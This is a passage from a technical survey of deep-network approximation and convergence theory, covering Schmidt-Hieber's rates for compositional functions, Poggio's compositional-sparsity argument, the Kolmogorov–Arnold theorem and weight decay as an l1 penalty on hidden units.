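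The first step is to approximate the parabola x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 by adding triangle waves. The first wave rises from 0 to 1/4 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. Each later wave has twice as many peaks as the one before, each a quarter as high. A network produces each later wave from the previous one, z, by computing max(z/2, 0) − max(z − c, 0), where c is half the height of the previous wave. At x = 1/4, the first wave equals 1/8, the second equals 1/16, and all later ones are zero. The sum is 3/16, which is the exact value of x(1 − x) at that point.

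With m waves, the sum equals the parabola at every multiple of 2^(−m), and the largest error between those points is 4^(−(m+1)). With ten waves, the largest error is 0.00000024, and the network needs about ten layers of three units each. A network with one hidden layer would need over a thousand units for the same approximation, because each unit adds at most one kink.

The network multiplies two numbers by writing their product as a difference of two squares, the same identity that turned the sine example into nested sums. To multiply more than two numbers, the network multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. All weights stay between −1 and 1. An older way of obtaining x² from a smooth activation function requires huge weights because it divides differences between almost equal numbers by a tiny number.

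The second step is to approximate a smooth function of t variables on the unit cube, using a grid with spacing 1/M in each direction. At each grid point, the function's Taylor polynomial is multiplied by a tent-shaped function that equals 1 at that point and falls to 0 at the neighbouring ones. The tents add up to 1 everywhere, so the sum of these products blends smoothly from one polynomial to the next. The approximation error is at most a constant times M^(−α). This takes (M + 1)^t polynomials, or 121 if t = 2 and M = 10. With 128 inputs, even M = 1 would require 2^128 of them.

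The last step is to assemble the subnetworks for the constituent functions. Those for one level run side by side and pass their results to the next level. If some are shallower than others, extra layers can pass their results along, because a ReLU leaves a nonnegative number unchanged. The weights between unconnected subnetworks are zero, so the number of nonzero weights grows only in proportion to the number of constituents. The whole network approximates f with a squared error of order φ and needs about nφ log n nonzero weights.

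### Fit against the number of nonzero weights

So a good network exists, but a method still has to pick one on the basis of noisy data. Let W be the largest number of nonzero weights we allow and L the depth. Consider all networks of this kind with weights between −1 and 1 and outputs within fixed bounds. Schmidt-Hieber proves that any method that returns such a network has a prediction error of at most

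4(A + Δ) + C × WL log n / n,

apart from some lower-order terms in the logarithm. A is the squared error of the network in the class that is closest to f. Δ is the expected difference between the training error that the method achieves and the lowest training error in the class. C depends only on the bounds on the outputs. Results of this form are known as oracle inequalities.

The last term comes from counting networks, much as the Lasso's logarithm comes from counting sets of variables. If we round every weight to a fine grid, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable networks is of order WL log n, including the choice of which weights are nonzero. The total number of weights has little effect on this count, because at most W units in any layer can carry a signal. The network may therefore have far more potential weights than there are observations.

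A larger W reduces A but raises the last term. Setting W to about nφ log n makes A of order φ and the last term of order φL log² n. The best depth is of order log n, which makes the prediction error at most of order φ log³ n if Δ is no larger than the other terms. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithms are probably an artefact of the proof.

The empirical risk minimiser has Δ = 0 by definition, so it achieves this rate. For other methods, Schmidt-Hieber also proves a lower bound on the prediction error. Once Δ exceeds a constant times φL log² n, the error lies between two fixed multiples of Δ. A network that fits the training data clearly worse than the best one is therefore also clearly further from f, because the limit on W prevents every network in the class from fitting much noise.

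Schmidt-Hieber sketches one way to bound Δ for stochastic gradient descent. A heuristic argument from the physics of disordered magnets suggests that all local minima of the training error lie in a narrow band above the global minimum. If someone made this rigorous, the width of the band would bound Δ for every method that ends up in a local minimum.

### Which architectures qualify

The theorem leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the network. Its outputs must be allowed to be as large as those of f, every hidden layer needs at least about nφ units, and W must be of order nφ log n. The depth can be at most of order nφ. In the original paper, it also had to be at least

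Σᵢ log₂(4 max(tᵢ, αᵢ)) × log₂ n.

This last condition turned out to be wrong. The original proof approximates multiplications to within about 1/n at every level. The errors of N local polynomials then add up to about N/n, which is too much if later levels are rough enough to magnify it. *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"* (Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, 2023) chooses the accuracy separately for each level. This multiplies the i-th term of the sum by (αᵢ + tᵢ)/(2αᵢ∗ + tᵢ). The factor is above 1 only if the later levels reduce the smoothness of level i by more than half. Otherwise the corrected condition permits shallower networks than before. The convergence rate stays the same.

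Upper bounds on the tᵢ and αᵢ are enough to choose the depth, and the width can be n. But W, the number of nonzero weights, has to match φ, which is unknown in practice. Schmidt-Hieber expects that a penalty on W could find the right value automatically, but he doesn't prove it. Kohler and Langer obtain the same rate with fully connected networks, for α ≥ 1.

### No estimator can do better

Schmidt-Hieber also proves that φ is a lower bound for every estimator, whether or not it uses a network. He assumes that the inputs are spread over the whole cube without large gaps or concentrations, and that no constituent takes more inputs than there are variables at any earlier level.

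This is the bump argument from the first section, with tᵢ in place of d. The small bumps go in the level i with the slowest rate. All earlier levels pass their inputs on unchanged, and each later level raises its input to the power min(αₗ, 1). A bump of width h has a height of about h^(αᵢ) at level i and h^(αᵢ∗) at the output. The largest bump that cannot be detected from the data has a squared height at the output of order n^(−2αᵢ∗/(2αᵢ∗+tᵢ)), which is φ.

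### A smooth tree and a rough one

A binary tree on 128 inputs has seven levels and 127 unknown functions. In the first level, 64 functions each take two of the inputs. In the second, 32 functions each take two of the first level's outputs, and so on. If every function has smoothness α = 2, no level reduces the smoothness of the levels before it, so αᵢ∗ = 2 throughout. With t = 2, the prediction error falls as n^(−4/6) = n^(−2/3), up to logarithms, the same rate as for a single function of two variables. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times the data, compared with 8.6 billion times for an arbitrary function of 128 variables with the same smoothness.

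With a million observations, n^(−2/3) is 0.0001. The corrected condition requires a depth of at least 14 log₂ n, or 279 layers, down from 419 in the original. The number of nonzero weights should be of order nφ log n, or about 1,400. That is only 11 for each of the 127 functions, so the omitted constants must be large.

If the error really includes the factor log³ n, it is about 2,600 times larger, 0.26 instead of 0.0001, and halving it from there takes 4.5 times the data instead of 2.8 times. The theorem therefore explains why 128 variables need not be hopeless, but we can't use it to determine how many observations are enough.

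The result also depends on the constituent functions being smooth. In a three-level tree on eight inputs, again with t = 2 but with α = 1/2 for every function, the first level has an effective smoothness of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

| Level | Number of functions | Effective smoothness | Error falls as | Data for half the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1/8 | n^(−1/9) | 512 times as much |
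| Second | 2 | 1/4 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| Third | 1 | 1/2 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |

The first level sets the rate, so the prediction error falls only as n^(−1/9). Each additional level doubles the number of inputs and halves the effective smoothness of the first level. For a tree of this kind with d inputs, the error therefore falls as n^(−1/(d + 1)), or n^(−1/129) with 128 inputs. An arbitrary function of d variables with smoothness 1/2 has the same rate, so the tree suffers the full curse of dimensionality even though none of its functions takes more than two inputs.

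So a small t is not enough. The slopes of the constituents must also be bounded, which means α ≥ 1, at least for all levels after the first. Even then, the slopes affect the constants. If every function in the smooth tree can double an error in its inputs, an error in the first level can be 64 times as large at the output.

### Why wavelets miss the structure

Schmidt-Hieber compares networks with wavelets, which are small localised waves, to see whether the fast rates for compositions distinguish networks from other standard methods. A wavelet estimator writes f as a weighted sum of products of one-variable wavelets, with one factor for each input. It estimates each weight by a simple average over the data and keeps only some of the terms.

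The test case is f(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function with smoothness α of at most 1. A network can compute the sum and then learn h from all n observations, so its error falls as n^(−2α/(2α+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The error of the wavelet estimator can't fall faster than n^(−2α/(2α+d)), the rate for an arbitrary function of d variables. With d = 10 and α = 1, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data for the network and 64 times as much for wavelets.

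The reason lies in the wavelets of width 2^(−j), which have about 2^(jd) positions in the cube. If h has detail at this scale everywhere, a fixed fraction of these wavelets have squared weights of order 2^(−j(2α+d)). Keeping a term adds a squared error of about 1/n from noise, while dropping it adds the square of its weight. At the scale where 2^(−j(2α+d)) = 1/n, each of these terms adds an error of about 1/n either way, so together they add about 2^(jd)/n, which equals n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

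Most of this effort is redundant because f takes the same value wherever the inputs have the same sum, so the weights in different parts of the cube carry the same information about h. But the wavelet estimator estimates each weight separately. Even using knowledge of f to choose the best set of terms to keep would not give a faster rate.

This comparison covers only one method. When h is smooth enough, the penalised least squares method of Horowitz and Mammen also reaches the one-variable rate for such functions. The advantage of networks in this theory is that a single class of networks works for many different compositions, without the statistician having to specify which variables combine with which.

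### New uses in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply the composition model to other statistical problems. Ren, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2026) use it for transfer learning, in which data from several groups help make predictions for one of them. Their method first fits a network to the pooled data from all groups, then fits a second network to the difference between one group and the overall average. If the two steps use separate data, the prediction error is, up to logarithms, the sum of the rate φ for the overall average, with all n observations, and the rate φ for the difference, with only the group's own observations. The method helps when the difference is a simpler function than the group's full regression function.

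They illustrate this with ten variables and a shared function |x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 1/2|, which they treat as a general ten-variable function with α = 1. The groups differ by multiples of |x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1/2|^(3/2), which they treat as a four-variable function with α = 3/2. For a group with 10,000 of the million observations, a separate fit has an error of 0.22 and the two-step method has an error of 0.12, ignoring constants and logarithms.

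Ren and colleagues point out that the same functions have other representations. In both cases, the sum is infinitely smooth and only a one-variable function is rough. With this representation, the error is 0.0022 for the separate fit and 0.0011 for the two-step method. The compositional structure reduces the error about a hundredfold in this example, while transfer only halves it.

In simulations, the two-step method did well at moderate sample sizes. With ten variables, five groups and 5,000 observations, it had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.066 for separate networks and 0.023 for a single pooled network. With 50,000 observations, the errors were 0.003, 0.005 and 0.019, respectively.

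Distributional regression estimates the whole distribution of the output for a given input, not just its average. *Distributional Regression for Arbitrary Response Variables Using ReLU Neural Networks* (Ren, Madrid Padilla and Madrid Padilla, 2026) estimates the probability that the output falls into a given set, as a function of the input x, for a whole family of nested sets, such as all balls around a reference point. If each of these probabilities is a composition of smooth functions, the largest mean squared error over the family, measured at the training inputs, is of order φ log⁴ n.

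This assumption is often no stronger than the one for ordinary regression. If y = f(x) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the probability that y is below c is Φ((c − f(x))/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability has the same compositional structure as f with one more level, which does not slow the convergence rate because Φ is infinitely smooth.

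The output can also be a more complicated object, such as the distribution of a patient's glucose readings over several days. Matabuena, Luo and Madrid Padilla (2026), in *Deep Learning for Random Objects in Metric Spaces*, require only a way to measure distances between such objects. For each of a set of earlier patients, they train a network to predict the squared distance between that patient's output and a new patient's, given the new patient's inputs. The prediction is the earlier output with the smallest predicted distance. Each network solves an ordinary regression problem, so the rates for compositions apply if the distances are compositions of smooth functions.

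All three papers analyse networks that minimise the training error exactly, so Δ is zero by assumption.

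## 2016–2026: The argument that every efficiently computable function is a sparse composition

The convergence rates for deep networks require the target to be a composition of smooth functions with few inputs each. Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues argue that this is hardly a restriction, because every function that a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time is a composition of functions with few inputs. They also argue that this explains why deep learning works. For functions of bits, the existence of such a composition is a theorem with a short proof. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the constituent functions are smooth, so the convergence rates don't follow from it.

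### Deep and shallow networks

The argument starts with approximation, where there is no noise and the target is known. In 2016 Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Poggio asked how many parameters a network needs to come within δ of a function at every point. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) answers this for a binary tree of d − 1 functions, each with two inputs and smoothness α. A deep network with the same tree structure needs on the order of (d − 1)δ^(−2/α) parameters. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of δ^(−d/α) parameters to approximate every function of d variables with smoothness α.

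For α = 2 and δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the numbers are as follows.

| Input variables d | Deep network matching the tree | Shallow network, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 10,000 |
| 32 | 310 | 10^16 |
| 128 | 1,270 | 10^64 |

The proof for shallow networks uses polynomials. A network with about k^d hidden units can closely reproduce any polynomial of degree k in d variables, and such polynomials approximate a function of smoothness α to within about k^(−α). Setting k^(−α) = δ gives about δ^(−d/α) units. For the tree, applying the same result with d = 2 gives a network of about δ^(−2/α) units for each constituent function.

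The errors add up from one level of the tree to the next. Suppose a constituent h receives two inputs that are each off by δ. The theorem bounds the derivatives of h tightly enough that these input errors change its output by at most δ, and replacing h with its own small network adds at most another δ. Each level therefore adds at most δ, so the total error after the seven levels of a tree with 128 inputs is at most 7δ.

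The result extends to compositions that aren't trees. Each constituent then contributes δ^(−t/α) parameters, with its own t and α. The network may also have more connections than the target needs, but the extra ones add parameters.

The exponential count for shallow networks refers to the hardest function among all smooth functions of d variables, and compositions make up a small part of that class. So the theorem doesn't show that any particular composition is hard for a shallow network. Some are easy. For example, Poggio and colleagues point out that depth brings no advantage for addition.

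For other compositions, deep networks do need far fewer units than shallow ones. Telgarsky proved that shallow networks need exponentially many units to compute certain highly oscillating functions that deep networks can compute with few units. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a function that needs exponentially many units with one hidden layer but only polynomially many with two. Poggio and colleagues' own bound doesn't establish a gap, because their lower bound on the error of a shallow network with N units, about 2^(−N/(d−1)), soon drops below their upper bound for the deep network, N^(−4/d), as N grows.

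The parity of d bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and a tree of two-input functions computes it. Poggio and colleagues are wrong that shallow neural networks need exponentially many units to compute parity. They infer this from a theorem by Johan Håstad about circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of levels, but a unit in a neural network, unlike those gates, can add up all its inputs. One hidden layer of d units is therefore enough, or 128 units for 128 bits. Unit j outputs 1 if at least j of the bits are 1, and the network adds these outputs with alternating signs. Three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

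### From a program to a circuit

Compositional sparsity limits the number of constituent functions to a polynomial in d, so strictly speaking it describes a family of functions, one for each d. An example is the family of functions that detect a car in larger and larger images.

*How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, 2023) sketched a proof that every efficiently computable function is a sparse composition. *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024) presented the result to mathematicians. Eran Malach suggested a version of the proof that turns a program into a circuit, and Danhofer and colleagues wrote it out.

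The program runs on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any algorithm. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is in one of finitely many states. In each step the head reads the symbol in its cell, overwrites it, changes its state and moves by at most one cell. A function is efficiently computable if the number of steps, T, grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of input bits.

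Writing the contents of the tape after each step in a new row lays out the whole computation as a grid. A cell's contents after a step depend only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step, including whether the head was there and in which state. The same small circuit can compute this update everywhere in the grid. The head can reach only about T cells in T steps, so about T² copies of the circuit reproduce the whole computation. Danhofer and colleagues use a conversion that needs only about T log T gates. For 128 input bits and T = 128² = 16,384 steps, that is about 230,000 gates (ignoring constants) instead of 268 million copies of the small circuit.

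Some gates in the polynomial-size circuit may have many inputs. A tree of k − 1 two-input gates can replace an AND or OR gate with k inputs, so an AND of 12 bits becomes 11 gates. This increases the circuit's size by at most a polynomial factor. Every gate is now a function of at most two bits, which completes the proof with t = 2.

To compute parity, for example, a Turing machine can read the bits from left to right and remember only whether the number of ones so far is odd. For 128 bits, this corresponds to a chain of 127 two-input gates, each of which combines the running parity with the next bit. A balanced binary tree of these gates also uses 127, but has only seven levels. Danhofer and colleagues leave open which of parity's possible decompositions a trained network would find.

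Adding two 64-digit binary numbers requires two functions at each position, one for the digit of the sum and one for the carry. Each function takes three inputs, the two digits and the incoming carry, so 128 functions with t = 3 are enough. A carry can travel through all 64 positions, so the leading digit of the result depends on all 128 input bits.

### What the theorem excludes

Compositionally sparse functions are extremely rare mathematically, but Poggio writes that they are in practice "all" functions. There are 2^(2^128) ways to assign one output bit to every combination of 128 input bits. In a circuit with two-input gates, each gate computes one of 16 functions of two earlier signals, so there are at most about 2^(44 million) circuits with a million gates. Almost every function of 128 bits therefore needs a far larger circuit. Nobody could run a program for those functions, so excluding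 them doesn't help to choose among the functions people might try to learn.

The same count shows how much data is enough if computing time is unlimited. Suppose the labels contain no noise and the target is one of M circuits. With high probability, any of these circuits that fits all n observations has an error rate of at most about (log M)/n. For an error rate of 1%, circuits with 127 gates need about 176,000 observations, and circuits with a million gates need about 3 billion. Efficient computability therefore prevents exponential growth in the amount of data needed for estimation. But a polynomial can still be large, since 128³ is about 2.1 million. It would be more useful to assume that the target has a small circuit, but that is a much stronger assumption than efficient computability. Finding the circuit is a separate problem, and Danhofer and colleagues accept that standard cryptographic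 assumptions rule out an efficient method that works for all circuits of polynomial size.

### From bits to real numbers

Poggio and Fraser conclude that the statisticians' assumption of a compositional regression function "can be avoided", but the statisticians' theorems require more than constituents with few inputs. They also require a fixed number of levels and constituents of known smoothness, and a circuit guarantees neither. Its depth may grow with d. It also works on bits, and converting a real number to bits is not a smooth operation, because the first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. A constituent with a jump has smoothness zero, so its effective smoothness is also zero, and the rate formula from the previous section gives no convergence.

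For real-valued functions, Poggio and Fraser require Lipschitz continuity, which is smoothness α = 1. This restricts only f as a whole, whereas the approximation theorem requires bounded slopes in every constituent function. The two requirements are not equivalent, although Poggio had treated them as if they were. For example, taking the cube root of x and then cubing the result gives back x, which is Lipschitz, but the cube root is infinitely steep at zero. This example has an obvious smoother decomposition, but the computability theorem does not ensure that every efficiently computable Lipschitz function has one.

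Poggio and Fraser also claim the converse, that sparse compositions are efficiently computable. This can hold only at a fixed accuracy, because a Lipschitz function of one variable is a sparse composition with one constituent, but computing it to many digits may take exponential time.

Poggio and Xu (2025), in *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, acknowledged that some of the earlier statements "may have been imprecise" and restated the claims formally. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, October 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, handles real numbers by fixing the precision in advance, rounding each input to b bits and the output to m bits. This leaves a function of bits that a circuit can compute. A few ReLU units then replace each gate. For example, max(u +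 v − 1, 0) equals the AND of u and v when both are exactly 0 or 1, so no errors build up from gate to gate.

The network comes within 2^(−m) of f at the rounded inputs. If f changes by at most C times the distance between two inputs, rounding adds an error of at most C × 2^(−b). With b = m = 10 and C = 1, the total error is at most 0.002. The size of the network grows only as a power of the number of bits, much slower than δ^(−2/α), because the gates are known operations on bits instead of arbitrary smooth functions. However, the network receives the bits of x rather than x itself, so the jumps still occur, but outside the network. The result also establishes only that such a network exists, and gives no rate for learning one from noisy data.

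Poggio also considers signals that aren't exact bits. If each of L levels can multiply errors by up to K, the final error is at most L × K^(L−1) times the error made at one level. With K = 2, this factor is 448 for the parity tree, which has seven levels, and about 10^40 for the chain, which has 127. The bound is pessimistic, but it shows how much the guarantee can depend on the decomposition. Poggio suggests replacing gates with smooth functions that agree with them at 0 and 1, but this doesn't remove the jumps in converting x to bits.

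Fixing the depth would restrict the class too much. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) defines compositional sparsity with a fixed number of levels, but L levels of functions with t inputs each can depend on at most t^L variables. With t = 2 and seven levels, the limit is 128 variables. Parity is easy to compute, but it depends on all d variables, so it would not be compositionally sparse under this definition as d grows. The paper's theorem about computable functions instead allows the depth to grow polynomially.

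### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

Kolmogorov's theorem on nested sums, mentioned in the previous section, shows how little it means to have few inputs when the constituents may be rough. Now known as the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, it provides one-variable functions g_q and ψ_pq for every continuous function f on the unit cube such that

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ_{q=0}^{2d} g_q(Σ_{p=1}^{d} ψ_pq(x_p)).

For d = 128, this takes 33,153 one-variable functions and 32,895 additions of two numbers. Every continuous function, even one that a computer can't evaluate efficiently, is therefore a composition of about 4d² functions with at most two inputs each.

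In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen interpreted the formula as a neural network with two hidden layers. Federico Girosi and Poggio objected two years later in a paper subtitled "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant", and Věra Kůrková replied with "Kolmogorov's theorem is relevant". Girosi and Poggio's objection was that the inner functions ψ_pq are continuous but very rough, and the outer functions g_q can vary wildly even if f is smooth. Much the same objection applies to Poggio's later argument from computability.

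Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, uses a simpler construction to explain where the roughness comes from. The construction packs all the inputs into one number. For example, alternating the digits of x₁ = 0.12 and x₂ = 0.34 gives 0.1324. This code is a sum of one-variable functions, because it equals 0.1020, which depends only on x₁, plus 0.0304, which depends only on x₂. An outer function can then unpack the digits and return f(x₁, x₂). The method works for every function, even a discontinuous one.

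But neighbouring codes can represent distant points. The code 0.4999… unpacks to x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, while 0.5000… unpacks to x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0. The outer function must therefore jump at 0.5 even when f(x₁, x₂) = x₂.

Schmidt-Hieber removes these jumps by leaving gaps between the codes. He writes the inputs in binary, interleaves their digits, replaces every 1 with a 2 and reads the result in base three, so distant points never have neighbouring codes. If f has smoothness α ≤ 1, the outer function has smoothness 0.63α/d, which is about 0.005 for α = 1 and d = 128.

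The outer function has one input instead of 128 but is extremely rough. The codes form a fractal of dimension 0.63, and the outer function's smoothness divided by this dimension is α/d, the same ratio as for the original function f. Approximating the outer function therefore takes as many parameters, up to constants, as approximating f directly. The curse of dimensionality now comes from the roughness of a constituent function instead of the number of inputs. For α > 1 the new representation is worse, because the outer function doesn't become correspondingly smoother as α increases.

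The construction also gives a deep ReLU network. The network extracts K binary digits of each input using about Kd parameters spread over roughly 2K layers. One wide layer with about 2^(Kd) parameters then computes the outer function, and the overall error is of order 2^(−αK). With d = 128 and K = 4, extracting the digits takes on the order of 500 parameters and computing the outer function takes about 10^154. Schmidt-Hieber concludes that the theorem corresponds more naturally to a deep network than to one with two hidden layers. Only the last hidden layer depends on f. Extracting the digits can also require very large weights, because the network approximates jumps with steep ramps.

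Avoiding the curse this way requires a restriction on the outer functions. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) proves better bounds for continuous functions whose outer functions are easy for deep networks to approximate. Schmidt-Hieber notes that the resulting rate is difficult to work out for a function known only to be smooth.

### Does computability explain deep learning?

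In his 2026 paper, Poggio argues that all AI runs on digital computers, so every function an AI model computes is compositionally sparse. He concludes that the success of today's large models "is not accidental". But the same reasoning applies to an untrained network with random weights and to a shallow network of moderate size, since both compute functions that are efficiently computable. A property that all these networks share can't explain why trained deep networks predict better.

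The argument applies to the function a network has to learn only if that function is efficiently computable. The function comes from the world, and it may be hard to compute even if a simple process generated the data. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but most computer scientists believe that recovering the primes from the product is hard. Poggio says it is unknown whether everything the brain does is efficiently computable, and he names emotions and drives as possible exceptions.

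Poggio also derives a prediction about transformers, the networks behind language models. Each row and column of the weight matrices in their feed-forward layers should need only a few nonzero weights, in proportion to t, so it should be possible to remove most of the others with little loss. The prediction doesn't follow from the theorem. Multiplying 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with no zeros takes a million multiplications and almost as many additions. Each of these operations has at most two inputs, so the result is still a sparse composition. Successful pruning would be evidence about what trained networks have learned, but it would not confirm the link to computability.

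In 2017, Poggio and colleagues observed that a composition of functions of few variables can approximate any function, but warned that "generic compositionality of this type does not guarantee good approximation properties by deep networks".

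## 2019–2026: From sparse weights to small norms

Schmidt-Hieber's rate for compositions holds for networks with fewer nonzero weights than observations. In a comment published with the theorem in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2020, one group of researchers objected that real networks are not this sparse. Most later theories limit the size of the weights instead of their number. This brings deep learning closer to the Lasso, because penalising the squared weights of a two-layer network amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on its hidden units. For deep networks, the new theories allow any number of weights but guarantee slower rates.

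### The 2020 exchange

*Discussion of "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-19, an image classifier with 143 million parameters. About 123 million of them are in fully connected layers, where each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. The weights in the first fully connected layer have a nearly Gaussian distribution, without the spike at zero that would appear if most of them were zero. The middle 98% lie between −0.0052 and 0.0057, compared with −0.0055 and 0.0052 for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The training set has about 1.2 million images, so the fully connected layers have about 100 weights per image, while the theorem is informative only with fewer than one per image.

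Schmidt-Hieber (2020) replied in *Rejoinder* that pruning a network after training can remove about 90% of the parameters in its fully connected layers without loss of performance. That would still leave VGG-19 with 12 million weights in these layers, ten times the number of images.

The second objection was that, because of large constants, a rate that doesn't depend on d may hold only for enormous samples. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this happens for the additive model f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), which Schmidt-Hieber treats as d one-variable functions followed by a sum with d inputs. To keep this infinitely smooth sum from slowing the rate, we have to set its smoothness to at least dα, where α is the smoothness of the fⱼ. The proof then approximates the sum with at least (dα + 1)^d local polynomials, but n observations allow only about n^(1/(2α+1)). With α = 2 and ten variables, n has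 to exceed 21^50, or about 10^66.

In a footnote, Ghorbani and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Each addition has two inputs and needs only 25 polynomials, so the requirement falls to about 10 million observations for any d (ignoring constants, which may grow with the number of levels). Schmidt-Hieber's simpler repair is to build one subnetwork for each fⱼ and add their outputs, which a network can do exactly. He puts the resulting error at d·n^(−2α/(2α+1)) log³ n, which is linear in d. (Taken literally, his sketch gives d^(6/5) for α = 2, because d approximation errors could all have the same sign. Both grow far more slowly than d^d.) This repair covers additive models, and the constants for other compositions remain unknown.

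Ghorbani and colleagues also mention the popular explanation that networks with so many weights predict well because stochastic gradient descent itself keeps the solution simple. They add that nobody knows which measure of complexity the algorithm controls, except in some simple examples.

Schmidt-Hieber doubts that such implicit regularisation is enough when the outputs are noisy and the network fits them perfectly. He considers a network with one input and fixed hidden units, so training changes only the output weights. Starting from zero, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. In a slightly smoothed version of the network, this sum equals the integral of the squared second derivative of the network's function. The network is therefore close to the natural cubic spline, the smoothest curve through all the points. A curve that passes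 through every noisy point can't converge to f as n grows.

He conjectures that the same holds for deep networks. The argument does not apply to training that stops before the fit is perfect. It is also less relevant to image classification, where, as he points out, most labels are correct, so there is little noise to fit.

### Fully connected networks with few weights

The fully connected networks of Kohler and Langer reach Schmidt-Hieber's rate without requiring any weights to be zero. Their width is fixed, and their depth is of order n^(t/(2(2α+t))) for n observations and constituents with t inputs and smoothness α ≥ 1. For the smooth binary tree on 128 inputs from the earlier section (t = 2, α = 2), the depth is of order n^(1/6), or ten layers for a million observations, ignoring constants.

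But these networks have even fewer weights than the sparse ones. Since the width is fixed, the number of weights is also of order n^(1/6), while Schmidt-Hieber's network for the same tree needs about n^(1/3) nonzero weights. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network regression estimates* (2019) gives the full proof, which uses depth to make up for the difference. A network with on the order of M^t layers approximates a smooth function of t variables to within about M^(−2α), while the standard construction with M^t local polynomials only achieves M^(−α).

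So the theorem removes the assumption of sparse weights but doesn't explain networks like VGG-19, which have many more weights than observations. Schmidt-Hieber also notes that, to approximate as well as possible, such extremely deep networks need weights that change abruptly when the target function changes slightly, which could make training unstable.

### Weight decay as an ℓ1 penalty

Practitioners often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In a network with one hidden layer, weight decay works like the Lasso, although the same penalty in ridge regression doesn't produce sparse solutions.

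Write the network as

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ max(wₖ·x − bₖ, 0),

where wₖ contains the input weights of unit k, bₖ is its shift and vₖ its output weight. Weight decay adds (λ/2) Σₖ (vₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²) to the training error. If we multiply wₖ and bₖ by some c > 0 and divide vₖ by c, the network still computes the same function, but the unit's share of the penalty becomes

(λ/2)(vₖ²/c² + c²‖wₖ‖²).

The product of the two terms in brackets doesn't depend on c, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The unit's penalty is then λ|vₖ|‖wₖ‖. For example, a unit with vₖ = 8 and ‖wₖ‖ = 0.5 has a penalty of 32.1λ. Rescaling both to 2 lowers it to 4λ, which equals λ × 8 × 0.5.

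In a network that minimises the penalised error, no unit's penalty can be reduced further in this way, so the total penalty is λ Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖. Rescaling each unit so that its input weights have length 1 gives it a new output weight cₖ, and the penalty becomes λ Σₖ |cₖ|. This is the Lasso penalty with hidden units in place of input variables, except that there are infinitely many candidate units, one for each direction and shift.

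Even so, few units are enough. Parhi and Nowak (2026), in *Compositional Function Spaces for Deep Learning*, recount their earlier theorem that, among the functions that fit n observations perfectly with the smallest possible penalty, at least one has at most n units plus a linear function.

This sparsity is measured in units rather than weights, so a unit with 128 nonzero input weights counts once. The penalty stays the same if we split a unit into 1,000 identical copies, each with a thousandth of its output weight, so a network can have many active units and still compute a function that needs only a few. A nearly Gaussian weight histogram like that of VGG-19 is therefore compatible with this sparsity but isn't evidence for it.

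With several outputs, vₖ is a vector and the penalty is λ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖‖wₖ‖. Suppose a unit has input weights of length 1, and two outputs use it with weights 3 and 4. The penalty is 5λ if they share the unit, since √(3² + 4²) = 5, but 7λ if each has its own copy. So weight decay favours networks whose outputs share a few densely connected units over networks with zeros scattered among their weights. Parhi and Nowak compare this penalty to a Lasso that selects variables for several regressions at once.

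### What the ℓ1 penalty on units achieves

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) analyses how well a network with infinitely many hidden units predicts when the ℓ1 norm of its output weights is limited, assuming the penalised error can be minimised exactly. Under that assumption, the same method adapts to several kinds of structure without the user specifying which is present.

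The bounds in the table are for a loss with bounded slope, such as the absolute error, so we can't compare them directly with the squared-error rates above. The bounds also omit logarithms of n. A projection here is a weighted sum of the input variables.

| Best predictor | Excess loss at most of order | Data for half the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | d^(1/2) n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
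| Network with k ReLU units | k d^(1/2) n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Sum of k functions of one projection each | k d^(1/2) n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Any function of 3 projections, α = 1 | d^(1/2) n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Any function of 128 variables, α = 1 | n^(−1/131) | 2.7 × 10^39 times |

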